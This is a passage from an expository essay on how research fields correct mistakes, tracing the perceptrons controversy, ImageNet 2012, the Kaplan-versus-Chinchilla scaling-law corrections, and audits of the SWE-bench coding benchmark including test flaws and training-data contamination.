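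Olazaran concludes that neither side had the intrinsically better case, and that money, institutions and rhetoric closed the debate. He makes a similar argument in a later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). The argument is persuasive about deeper networks, where neither side had more than a hunch or a hope. It is less persuasive about the theorems, since Block questioned their importance but not their truth. The disappointing experiments were also real evidence, and a funder could read them correctly and still be discouraged.

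Minsky and Papert wanted to stop what they saw as a waste of research money, and their own side of the field was competing for the same funding. Their pessimism was therefore motivated, but there is no sign that it was insincere.

Methods for training several layers had already been published when the book came out, but the people who needed them had not looked where they were published. According to *Historical Context and Timeline*, a page from a university course, Ivakhnenko and Lapa had trained deep networks one layer at a time in 1965. Shun'ichi Amari proposed a more general method in 1967, but he published it in Japanese, and few people in the West heard of it until much later.

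The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls this the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh on two people who said they were guessing and invited others to refute them. Readers did much of the damage by leaving out that qualification, as they did with the 1966 report on machine translation.

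### Two theories of how fields change their minds

In Thomas Kuhn's 1962 theory, researchers doing what he called normal science share a paradigm and use it to solve puzzles. They set aside most results that don't fit, often sensibly, because many of these anomalies are eventually solved. If important ones resist for long enough, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. They then try alternatives, and a successful one replaces the old paradigm. Kuhn also thought the two sides in such a dispute often disagree about what counts as a good solution, which is one reason argument alone rarely settles it.

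The philosopher Imre Lakatos replied, around 1970, that a field usually contains several rival research programmes at once. Each has a core of assumptions that its supporters protect by adjusting less central ones. A programme is progressing if these adjustments lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Researchers tend to move to a progressing programme, but sticking with a degenerating one is not irrational, because it can recover.

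If Kuhn was right, symbolic AI should have got into serious trouble before many people gave neural networks another chance. If Lakatos was right, a few stubborn people could have brought them back while symbolic AI was still doing well.

### Backpropagation and the digit readers

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train hidden units to do useful things. Others had described the method earlier, but their demonstration made it famous.

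It replaces the all-or-nothing unit with one whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so that a small change in any weight changes the answer slightly. After each example, the program measures the error at the output. It then works backwards with the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. For a hidden unit that feeds a single output,

hidden unit's error signal = output's error signal × connecting weight × slope of the hidden unit's curve.

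Suppose that in a smooth version of the exclusive-or network, both inputs are on and the output is too high, with an error signal of 0.2. If the weight from the hidden unit to the output is −2 and the slope of the hidden unit's activation function is 0.25, the hidden unit's error signal is 0.2 × (−2) × 0.25 = −0.1. The minus sign means that the unit should have been more active, so the program increases the weights on its inputs. The unit will then lower the output more the next time. Each hidden unit gets its own correction this way, which the training procedure for the single-layer perceptron could not provide.

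Unlike Rosenblatt's procedure, backpropagation has no general guarantee of finding the right weights. Researchers never really found the theorem that Minsky and Papert had thought possible, but backpropagation worked often enough without it.

Symbolic AI was not in crisis when the conjecture was overturned after 17 years. In the early 1980s companies were selling expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and Japan had launched an $850 million computing programme that emphasised AI. Symbolic programs were weak at recognising speech and images, and neural network researchers took advantage of this, but it had not destabilised the field. Lakatos's theory fits this period better. Olazaran lists about a dozen people, Hinton among them, who kept the neglected neural network programme going through the 1970s. Many of them were in Europe.

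The revival did not convince everyone, even after networks came into commercial use. From 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1998 a system based on this work was reading several million cheques a day. A sceptic could still say that reading digits was a small problem, with tiny images and only ten possible answers. Support vector machines, a rival method with better-understood mathematics, read digits nearly as well.

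The evidence from speech recognition was stronger. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a network with many layers to cut the word errors in transcripts of telephone conversations by about a third. But the network was one part of a larger speech system, and people who worked on images probably thought the result had little to do with their work.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that paid workers recruited online sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, its creators ran an annual contest on a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs made five guesses for each test image, and their top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five was right.

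The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that got about 15%. The runner-up, which used conventional methods, got about 26%, roughly the same as the 2011 winner. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 16.4% for AlexNet, which is the score of a version trained only on the contest's own images.)

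Several features of the contest probably explain why this result persuaded people when the cheque readers had not. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers kept the test answers secret after the first year to discourage teams from tuning their programs to them. Teams uploaded their predictions and a server marked them. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) compares the format to a closed-book exam. Bar-Hillel had wanted outsiders to choose the text in demonstrations of machine translation, and in this contest outsiders chose the pictures. The 2012 test also used 100,000 pictures, so luck in the choice of pictures would typically shift a score by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

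The contest also avoided the disagreement over standards that Kuhn described. Vision researchers had accepted the scoring rule before they knew who would win, and the best conventional programs were in the same ranking. Researchers who had tried to do well on the test could not easily dismiss it as unimportant afterward.

Others could copy the winner, and within a year most of the leading entries were similar networks. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5% wrong, but the people who called the 2015 result superhuman overstated it. The contest only tested naming 1,000 categories, over a hundred of them dog breeds, and seeing involves much more. The main correction, which came 43 years after *Perceptrons*, was still right.

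Kuhn's theory fits this case better than it fits the events of 1986, except that the crisis came later than the theory predicts. Computer vision had no obvious crisis until the result of the ImageNet contest created one. The field then replaced its methods about as quickly and completely as in any case Kuhn described.

### How much was data and computing power?

AlexNet differed from the digit readers mostly in scale, though it also included some useful improvements to the training method. Both learned by backpropagation, and both were convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. LeCun's best-known digit reader, from 1998, had about 60,000 adjustable weights and learned from 60,000 small images. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Its training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

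Nobody could have trained a network on that scale in 1970. Olazaran quotes a 1987 estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. If the same rate held from 1970 to 2012, AlexNet's training would have cost about 250 million times as much in 1970. There was also no internet to supply the photographs. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless at the time, even with more money.

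Even if every reader in 1969 had understood exactly what Minsky and Papert had proved, nobody would have built AlexNet in the 1970s, because there was too little data and computing power. But the misreading probably delayed backpropagation by some years, since the method needs no large computer to solve exclusive-or and a better-funded field might well have taken it up before 1986. AlexNet, the result that would convince everyone, also depended on somebody still working on networks when computers became cheap enough.

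### Does a field have to wait for funerals?

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences.

The economists identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Using software that matches articles by content rather than by citations, they found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared how publishing changed after the death in these subfields and in 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. The two groups were matched on factors such as the scientist's age and the citations to the article that defined the subfield.

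Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with, so the total rose by about 5%, though the estimated increase is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The growth was concentrated in important work. Output by non-collaborators rose by about 38% among the most cited 1% of papers but did not rise among the least cited quarter. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and they drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

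There is little sign that the stars had been blocking non-collaborators. Only three of the 452 had sat on a government funding panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. But non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, and by a statistically insignificant 4% after the deaths of the others. Azoulay and colleagues infer that non-collaborators had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field.

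This only partly supports Planck. The newcomers generally worked on the subfield's existing questions and did not overturn its conclusions. Their total output did not rise, so they published correspondingly less on their old subjects. Earlier studies had found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary idea. The economists also warn that their results may not apply to fields that need expensive shared equipment, or to industrial research.

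The neural network case does not follow Planck's pattern. Rosenblatt, the leading advocate, died early, while Minsky and Papert lived until 2016, long enough to see their guess refuted and the ImageNet contest won by a neural network. The winning team was Hinton, who had worked on networks in the 1970s, and two of his students. Like the newcomers in the study, they were largely outsiders to the mainstream of their field, computer vision. But they did not have to wait for anyone to die, because the contest was open to all and its server scored every entry by the same rule.

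## The scaling laws for language models and their replications

The ImageNet contest convinced researchers that large networks trained on a lot of data could perform very well, but it didn't show how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between size and data. From 2020 to 2022, most developers of large language models followed published advice and, as a result, built models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Other researchers found the error by measuring again, and later found errors in the correction.

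### What a scaling law is

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its parameters are its adjustable weights. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Each parameter needs about six operations per token, so

C ≈ 6ND,

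where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. On a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model has to halve the amount of text.

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters (N), the amount of training data (D) or the training compute (C). Developers want such laws because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. They train many small models, fit the law, and extrapolate to the largest one.

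The best-known early laws come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew. They also wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," because as the compute budget C grew, the best number of parameters rose in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens only in proportion to C^0.27.

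Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put both exponents at about 0.5. This makes a big difference when budgets grow quickly. Under the 2020 law, a developer with 100 times more compute should use 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times as many parameters and 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times as much text. With exponents of 0.5, both should grow tenfold. Both plans use the whole budget, since 29 × 3.5 and 10 × 10 are both about 100, but the model built under the 2020 law is nearly three times as large and trained on about a third as much text.

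### A contradiction in the original paper

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their laws. They had no theory to explain the laws, and they noted that an earlier study had found that data should grow faster than model size, while they had found that it should grow more slowly. Their laws also contradicted each other, because under their plan the amount of text grew so slowly that, with enough compute, the predicted loss would be lower than that much text could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must fail at or before that point.

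They suggested that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. A more mundane possibility was that one of the exponents was wrong. In Kuhn's terms this was an anomaly, and setting it aside was reasonable while that point lay far beyond any model they had trained. By the end of 2021, models were close to that point. Gopher, a model from the British AI company DeepMind, took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train.

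Nobody seems to have had a motive for the mistaken belief that model size mattered most. Liebig's false belief about protein helped sell meat extract, but this one only led developers to pay more for worse models.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best size in three ways.

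- They trained models of each size for several different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Plotting loss against size gave a valley for each budget, and they fitted a parabola to find the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

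In the formula, E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows. The best division of a budget between model size and data minimizes the sum of these two terms.

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size. All three implied that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too big. The best model for the same compute would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

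Hoffmann and colleagues then built one, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

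The older models came from different developers and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the later ones had followed the 2020 law and GPT-3's training setup. Their errors were therefore correlated, and their agreement was not independent support for that figure.

On a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher got 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On a separate set of 62 tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher averaged 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat the much larger Megatron-Turing model on most of the tests used for both.

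The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla used a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and a slightly different mix of text. It was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore relied less on tests of pure text prediction. These differences might explain part of the gap, but they probably don't explain why a model a quarter of Gopher's size scored higher on almost every test.

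This test mattered because the small runs alone could not settle the question. Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so Hoffmann and colleagues were extrapolating a long way, as Kaplan and colleagues had. The correction came 26 months after the original paper.

### Why the first law was wrong

Chinchilla showed that the 2020 advice was wrong, but not why. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule. This was plausible, but two groups tested it independently in 2024 and found that it explained little. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model, designed for about 130 billion tokens, and had compared losses partway through. A model measured at that point has not had the benefit of the low rate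 at the end, so short training looks worse than it is.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found their main answer without training anything. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. In a large model the table is a negligible part of the whole, but in a small one it can be most of it. For models like Chinchilla's, Pearce and Song estimated that

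total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N leaves out the embeddings. If N is 1 million, the model has another 4.7 million parameters that nobody counted. If N is 10 million, it has another 10 million or so, and if N is 1.5 billion, only another 54 million.

Suppose a researcher increases the number of counted parameters, N, from 1 million to 10 million. The total grows only from 5.7 million to 20 million, or about 3.5-fold. If data should grow in proportion to the total, it also needs to grow only 3.5-fold. A researcher who looks at the counted parameters, which grew tenfold, will conclude that size should grow much faster than data.

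Pearce and Song then simulated the Chinchilla study without the embedding parameters and with models as small as those of 2020. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, close to the original 0.73. As a check, they trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters. They got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Using several learning-rate schedules per model instead of one raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

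Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced the wrong answer, then changed one part of the procedure after another. These are their results on one of two collections of web text.

| Cumulative change | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Procedure close to the 2020 original | 0.84 |
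| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction over the whole vocabulary, understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warmup, an opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model in 2020. That was longer than the best full training run for some of the small models, so small models needed extra text just to get through it. The original procedure also updated the weights only about once every half a million tokens, which gave small models just a few hundred updates.

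The learning rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed moved the exponent by only 0.03. Porian and colleagues also reached an exponent of 0.50 without decaying the learning rate, although decaying it lowered the loss.

The two explanations overlap because many models use the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them, so "embedding parameters" and "last layer" can refer to the same omitted parameters. Pearce and Song consider this omission the primary cause of the error, while Porian and colleagues find that the warmup and the tuning mattered too. They disagree partly because they were explaining different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for the infrequent updates. Pearce and Song explained the adjusted figure, and Porian and colleagues started from the raw one. Porian and colleagues also used about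 a thousand times more compute, so their account of the warmup is probably closer to what happened in 2020.

Porian and colleagues also found a likely reason the error was hard to notice. The long warmup and infrequent updates made the small models' losses too high, while the uncounted last layer made their compute look too low. Perhaps by coincidence, these mistakes nearly cancelled, so the predicted loss for a given amount of compute was about right and only the advice on how to divide the compute was wrong. A developer that only checked a new model's loss against the prediction would have had little reason to suspect an error.

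Repeating the study would not necessarily have helped either. A 2020 follow-up, with several of the same authors, extended the work beyond language and found roughly the same exponent of 0.73. According to Porian and colleagues, it used the same long warmup and left out the same part of the compute.

### Errors in the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their formula gave a lower exponent than their other two methods, and attributed the difference to a slight curvature in the data. They reported that the exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455, which is an extremely precise estimate.

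In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research institute Epoch AI tried to repeat the calculation. They did not have the original data, so they rebuilt it from a figure that showed each training run as a coloured dot. They converted the figure into a file that listed every dot, then read the model size and compute from each dot's position and the loss from its colour. They recovered 245 runs and set five aside as outliers.

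From the remaining 240 runs, they estimated a range for the exponent about 0.05 wide, fifty times wider than the published one. The width of the range shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range as narrow as the published one would have required 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

The mistake was in the program that searched for the best constants. It reduced the error of the fit step by step and stopped when the improvements became negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues had given it the average error per run instead of the sum. The average was hundreds of times smaller, so improvements looked negligible and the program stopped too soon. To find the range, they had repeated the search on random samples of their runs, but each search ended close to where it had started, so the answers barely differed. One of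 the lead authors confirmed the mistake after the first version of the critique appeared.

Rounding the exponent β made the problem worse. The paper gave it as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the value 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file. With 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%, since (10¹¹)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13.

The faulty formula implied that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The repaired one gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods and with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. The 2022 correction therefore contained an overcorrection, which did Chinchilla no harm because Hoffmann and colleagues had two other methods to rely on. But other researchers had used the formula's constants without the other two methods, for example to test theories of why scaling laws exist.

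The repaired formula also gives a rough estimate of the original error's effect. Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss, and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08. If the formula is right, a model with well-balanced size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy. Hoffmann and colleagues had listed the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models, but calculating the parameters from those dimensions in the standard way gave a different count for every model, by as much as 15.2%. But the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count Schaeffer and colleagues used.

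They then deliberately distorted the counts to see which errors would have mattered. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but kept it steady as compute grew, and random errors mostly made it less certain. But adding the same number of parameters to every model, or exaggerating the differences between small and large ones, made the best ratio drift as compute grew. Leaving out the embeddings in 2020 was an error of this kind, because it changed the counts for small models much more than for large ones.

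Fitting parabolas, which may be the most popular of the three methods, has problems too. Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the valleys are usually lopsided, so the bottom of the fitted parabola lies a little to one side of the true minimum. This error occurs even in artificial data without noise. For Chinchilla's own formula it is small, about 4% if the models range from a sixteenth of the best size to sixteen times it.

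The error can be larger in real experiments. Czech and colleagues read the data for Meta's Llama 3 off a published figure, using the same method as Besiroglu and colleagues. They calculated that the parabolas overstated the best number of tokens for the largest Llama 3 model by about 60%. That would have wasted 6.5% of the training compute, or around $1.4 million, though their range was $412,000 to $2.9 million. Most of the error came from test budgets where the model sizes were not centred on the best size or the curve was too shallow to locate its lowest point. Without those budgets, the parabolas and the formula nearly agreed.

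A 60% error led to a penalty of only 6.5% because the loss curve is almost flat near its minimum. The errors that researchers have found since 2022 are real, but they have much smaller effects than the one that produced Gopher.

### How far the laws can be trusted in 2026

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up, but it applies more narrowly than people often assume. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model. Many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. They are pursuing a different goal, so this is not another overcorrection.

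The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also depend on how developers set up their networks. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report preliminary evidence that the ratio would change with scale under one alternative scheme. They also think the standard formula has little theoretical support, and found that a small neural network predicted losses more accurately than the formula did.

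Predictions of the loss itself far beyond the data are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits* (October 2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they fitted the formula in the usual way, then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They extended all of these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data and used them to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach a given loss. The highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

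Some of this spread comes from careless searches for the best fit, like the early stopping of 2022. The usual procedure left a fitting error between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better searching does not always remove the spread, since in an artificial example two fits within 1% of the best possible still disagreed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a method that finds the whole range of predictions consistent with the data, so that developers don't mistake one arbitrary curve for the only answer. Investors and anyone else planning around the compute that AI will need should also want that range.

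These results don't undermine the case against the 2020 law, because DeepMind tested the extrapolation by training Chinchilla and comparing it with Gopher.

### What made replication work

The researchers who corrected these laws relied heavily on what others had published. Kaplan and colleagues had described their warmup and their way of counting parameters, so Porian and colleagues could reproduce both and then remove them. Besiroglu and colleagues needed only a figure to find a discrepancy, and the original team's answers to their questions confirmed that it came from a bug.

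The work also took little compute. Each set of runs in Porian and colleagues' table used between about 1/3,700 and 1/1,900 of Gopher's compute. Barkeshli and colleagues recovered the gap between the laws of 2020 and 2022 with networks only two layers deep. Such small runs were enough partly by luck, because the mistakes of 2020 had their largest effects in small models, which university researchers can afford to train. They could not have trained the models needed to find an error that appeared only at Gopher's scale.

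Developers had a financial reason to check the scaling laws. DeepMind was spending so much on models like Gopher that 400 smaller runs were a sensible investment, since a better answer would recover their cost on the next large model. Academic curiosity seems to have been enough to motivate the later work, but that work was slower. It took more than four years for someone to explain the 2020 error, and two to find the faulty search of 2022.

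Different kinds of replication also found different things. Re-analysing the same data exposed the faulty search but could not have revealed a bad warmup, which had already affected every loss in the data. Repeating the original procedure faithfully gave the original wrong answer. Hoffmann and colleagues exposed that error by designing their own study of the same question, and Porian and colleagues found its causes by changing the original procedure one step at a time.

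Correcting such errors becomes harder if companies stop publishing their scaling results. Czech and colleagues could estimate the cost of Llama 3's error because Meta had published its curves, and outsiders can't do the same for a company that doesn't. Researchers also have to rely on old data for longer. One of the four data sets that Mlodozeniec and Frei used in 2026 was Epoch AI's reconstruction of the Chinchilla figure, even though Frei works at Google DeepMind, the successor to the company that produced the original.

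A secretive company could still catch its own expensive mistakes by running a test like Chinchilla, but its competitors would not learn from the result, and subtler mistakes might last much longer. Hoffmann and colleagues did not notice that their search for the best fit had stopped early, even though they had all of their data. Outsiders found the error by reconstructing the data from the coloured dots in a published figure.

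The financial motive also gives companies a reason to look for only some errors. A company that divides its compute badly wastes money, so it has a reason to check. If its scaling law leads it to underestimate what its next model will be able to do, it gets a better product than it expected, and perhaps a more dangerous one, but has no financial loss to investigate.

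## The SWE-bench coding tests and their audits

Since 2023, many people have relied on SWE-bench to judge how well language models can program. It is a family of benchmarks in which a model has to fix bugs and add features in real software. The original test made models look much worse than they were. OpenAI helped repair it in 2024, gave up on the repaired version in February 2026, and recommended a replacement, which it rejected in July.

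### How a SWE-bench task works

Users of code shared on the website GitHub can report problems, known as issues. Someone then proposes a change that resolves the issue, often with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is an exam for AI models built from these issues, changes and tests.

SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python software projects. A change qualified only if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue, and it altered the project's tests. At least one test also had to fail without the change and pass with it. These filters left 2,294 tasks.

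The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and that code averages 438,000 lines. It writes a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and it must not break the ones that already passed. Claude 2, the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

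A computer can grade thousands of patches this way without anyone reviewing the code. But the people who wrote the tests were checking one particular fix. Their tests might reject correct code by requiring a detail that nobody could infer from the issue, or accept wrong code by leaving part of the problem untested.

### The repair of 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, so a test that understated their ability was a safety problem. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers checked 1,699 of the tasks. Each task got separate ratings from three programmers, and OpenAI dropped it if even one of them saw a serious flaw. The programmers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped 68.3% in all and worked with the creators of SWE-bench to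 release 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. The Verified tasks were somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. So the field's main coding test had badly understated models' abilities for ten months.

OpenAI thanked Tao Lin for first pointing out many of the flaws. It also warned of a problem it had not fixed. The tasks came from public code, so models had probably seen some of them in training, along with the solutions. Jimenez and colleagues had checked for this in 2023 by comparing models' results on tasks from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both. GPT-4 did worse on the newer tasks, but it solved so few tasks from either period that the difference proved little.

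### Early warnings from outside

Two months after OpenAI released Verified, outside researchers published *SWE-Bench+* (2024), a study of 251 patches that had passed the original tests. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), 12.75% of those patches were wrong, and in 32.67% of cases the issue contained the complete solution. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that a wrong patch can pass because the grading program runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere. *What's in a Benchmark?* also cites a study of three systems on Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

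These flaws made scores too high, whereas OpenAI had mostly been removing flaws that made them too low.

Brand and Denain (2025) were more reassuring in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI. They pointed out that real bug reports often suggest a fix, so a task that includes a suggested fix is not necessarily faulty. They also examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this sample they estimated an error rate of 6% for the whole test, or 10% if tasks that only one or two systems had solved were invalid equally often.

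Brand and Denain were "confident" that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. OpenAI later put it at 16% or more. They were confident partly because three people had already checked every task in 2024, so Brand and Denain's review relied to some extent on the work it was reviewing. They did rate the risk of contamination as high.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the test 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

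The auditors concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

One task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had reported that its diagrams ignored type hints, the labels that programmers add to show what kind of data a piece of code expects. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the user's report. A model could fix the diagrams correctly and still fail if it gave its own helper a different name, because the tests would stop with an error before checking anything.

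OpenAI judged the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best programmer. That puts a ceiling on what a model could fairly score:

138 × 0.594 ≈ 82 flawed tasks, and (500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The top score of 80.9% corresponds to about 404 tasks, 14 short of the 418 that a model could fairly solve. On these figures, progress had slowed because few fairly solvable tasks remained.

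The flawed tasks had mattered much less when models were weaker. GPT-4o failed 334 of the 500 tasks in 2024, so the 82 flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. For a model that failed only 96 tasks, they could account for up to about 85%.

### Contamination pushed the other way

This arithmetic assumes that no model passed a flawed task, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

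If the model with the top score had also passed 31 unfair tasks by remembering what the real programmers did, it would have solved only about 373 of the 418 fair ones, or 89%, leaving 45 unsolved rather than 14. Unfair tests lowered scores while memory raised them, so a total of about 80% looked believable for a good but imperfect programmer. Repairing only the tests would have inflated the scores further. Two mistakes in the 2020 scaling-law study had hidden each other in much the same way.

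To see how far contamination went, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task, and 15 turns to draw details out of three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced parts of some descriptions or solutions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced one solution from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, as Clever Hans's questioners did through their body language, OpenAI had another model check for such leaks.

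OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. That is plausible, but OpenAI published only a few of its strongest examples of contamination, which are not enough to establish it. It also gave no estimate of how many points contamination had added to any model's score.

The audit was also likely to miss tests that accepted wrong code, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed. Those tasks could reveal tests that rejected correct code, but a model passes tests that are too lenient. If 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, as in the earlier study, about six points of an 80.9% score would come from wrong answers, though the rate for newer models may well be different.

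### SWE-Bench Pro and the second retraction

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had designed it to avoid both contamination and unfair tests. They took public code only from projects with copyleft licences, whose conditions they expected to keep the code out of commercial training data, and bought private code from start-ups. To make the tests fairer, they had people review them and write out each task's requirements, including the names of any functions the tests needed. Such requirements would have given models the name `get_annotation` in the pylint task.

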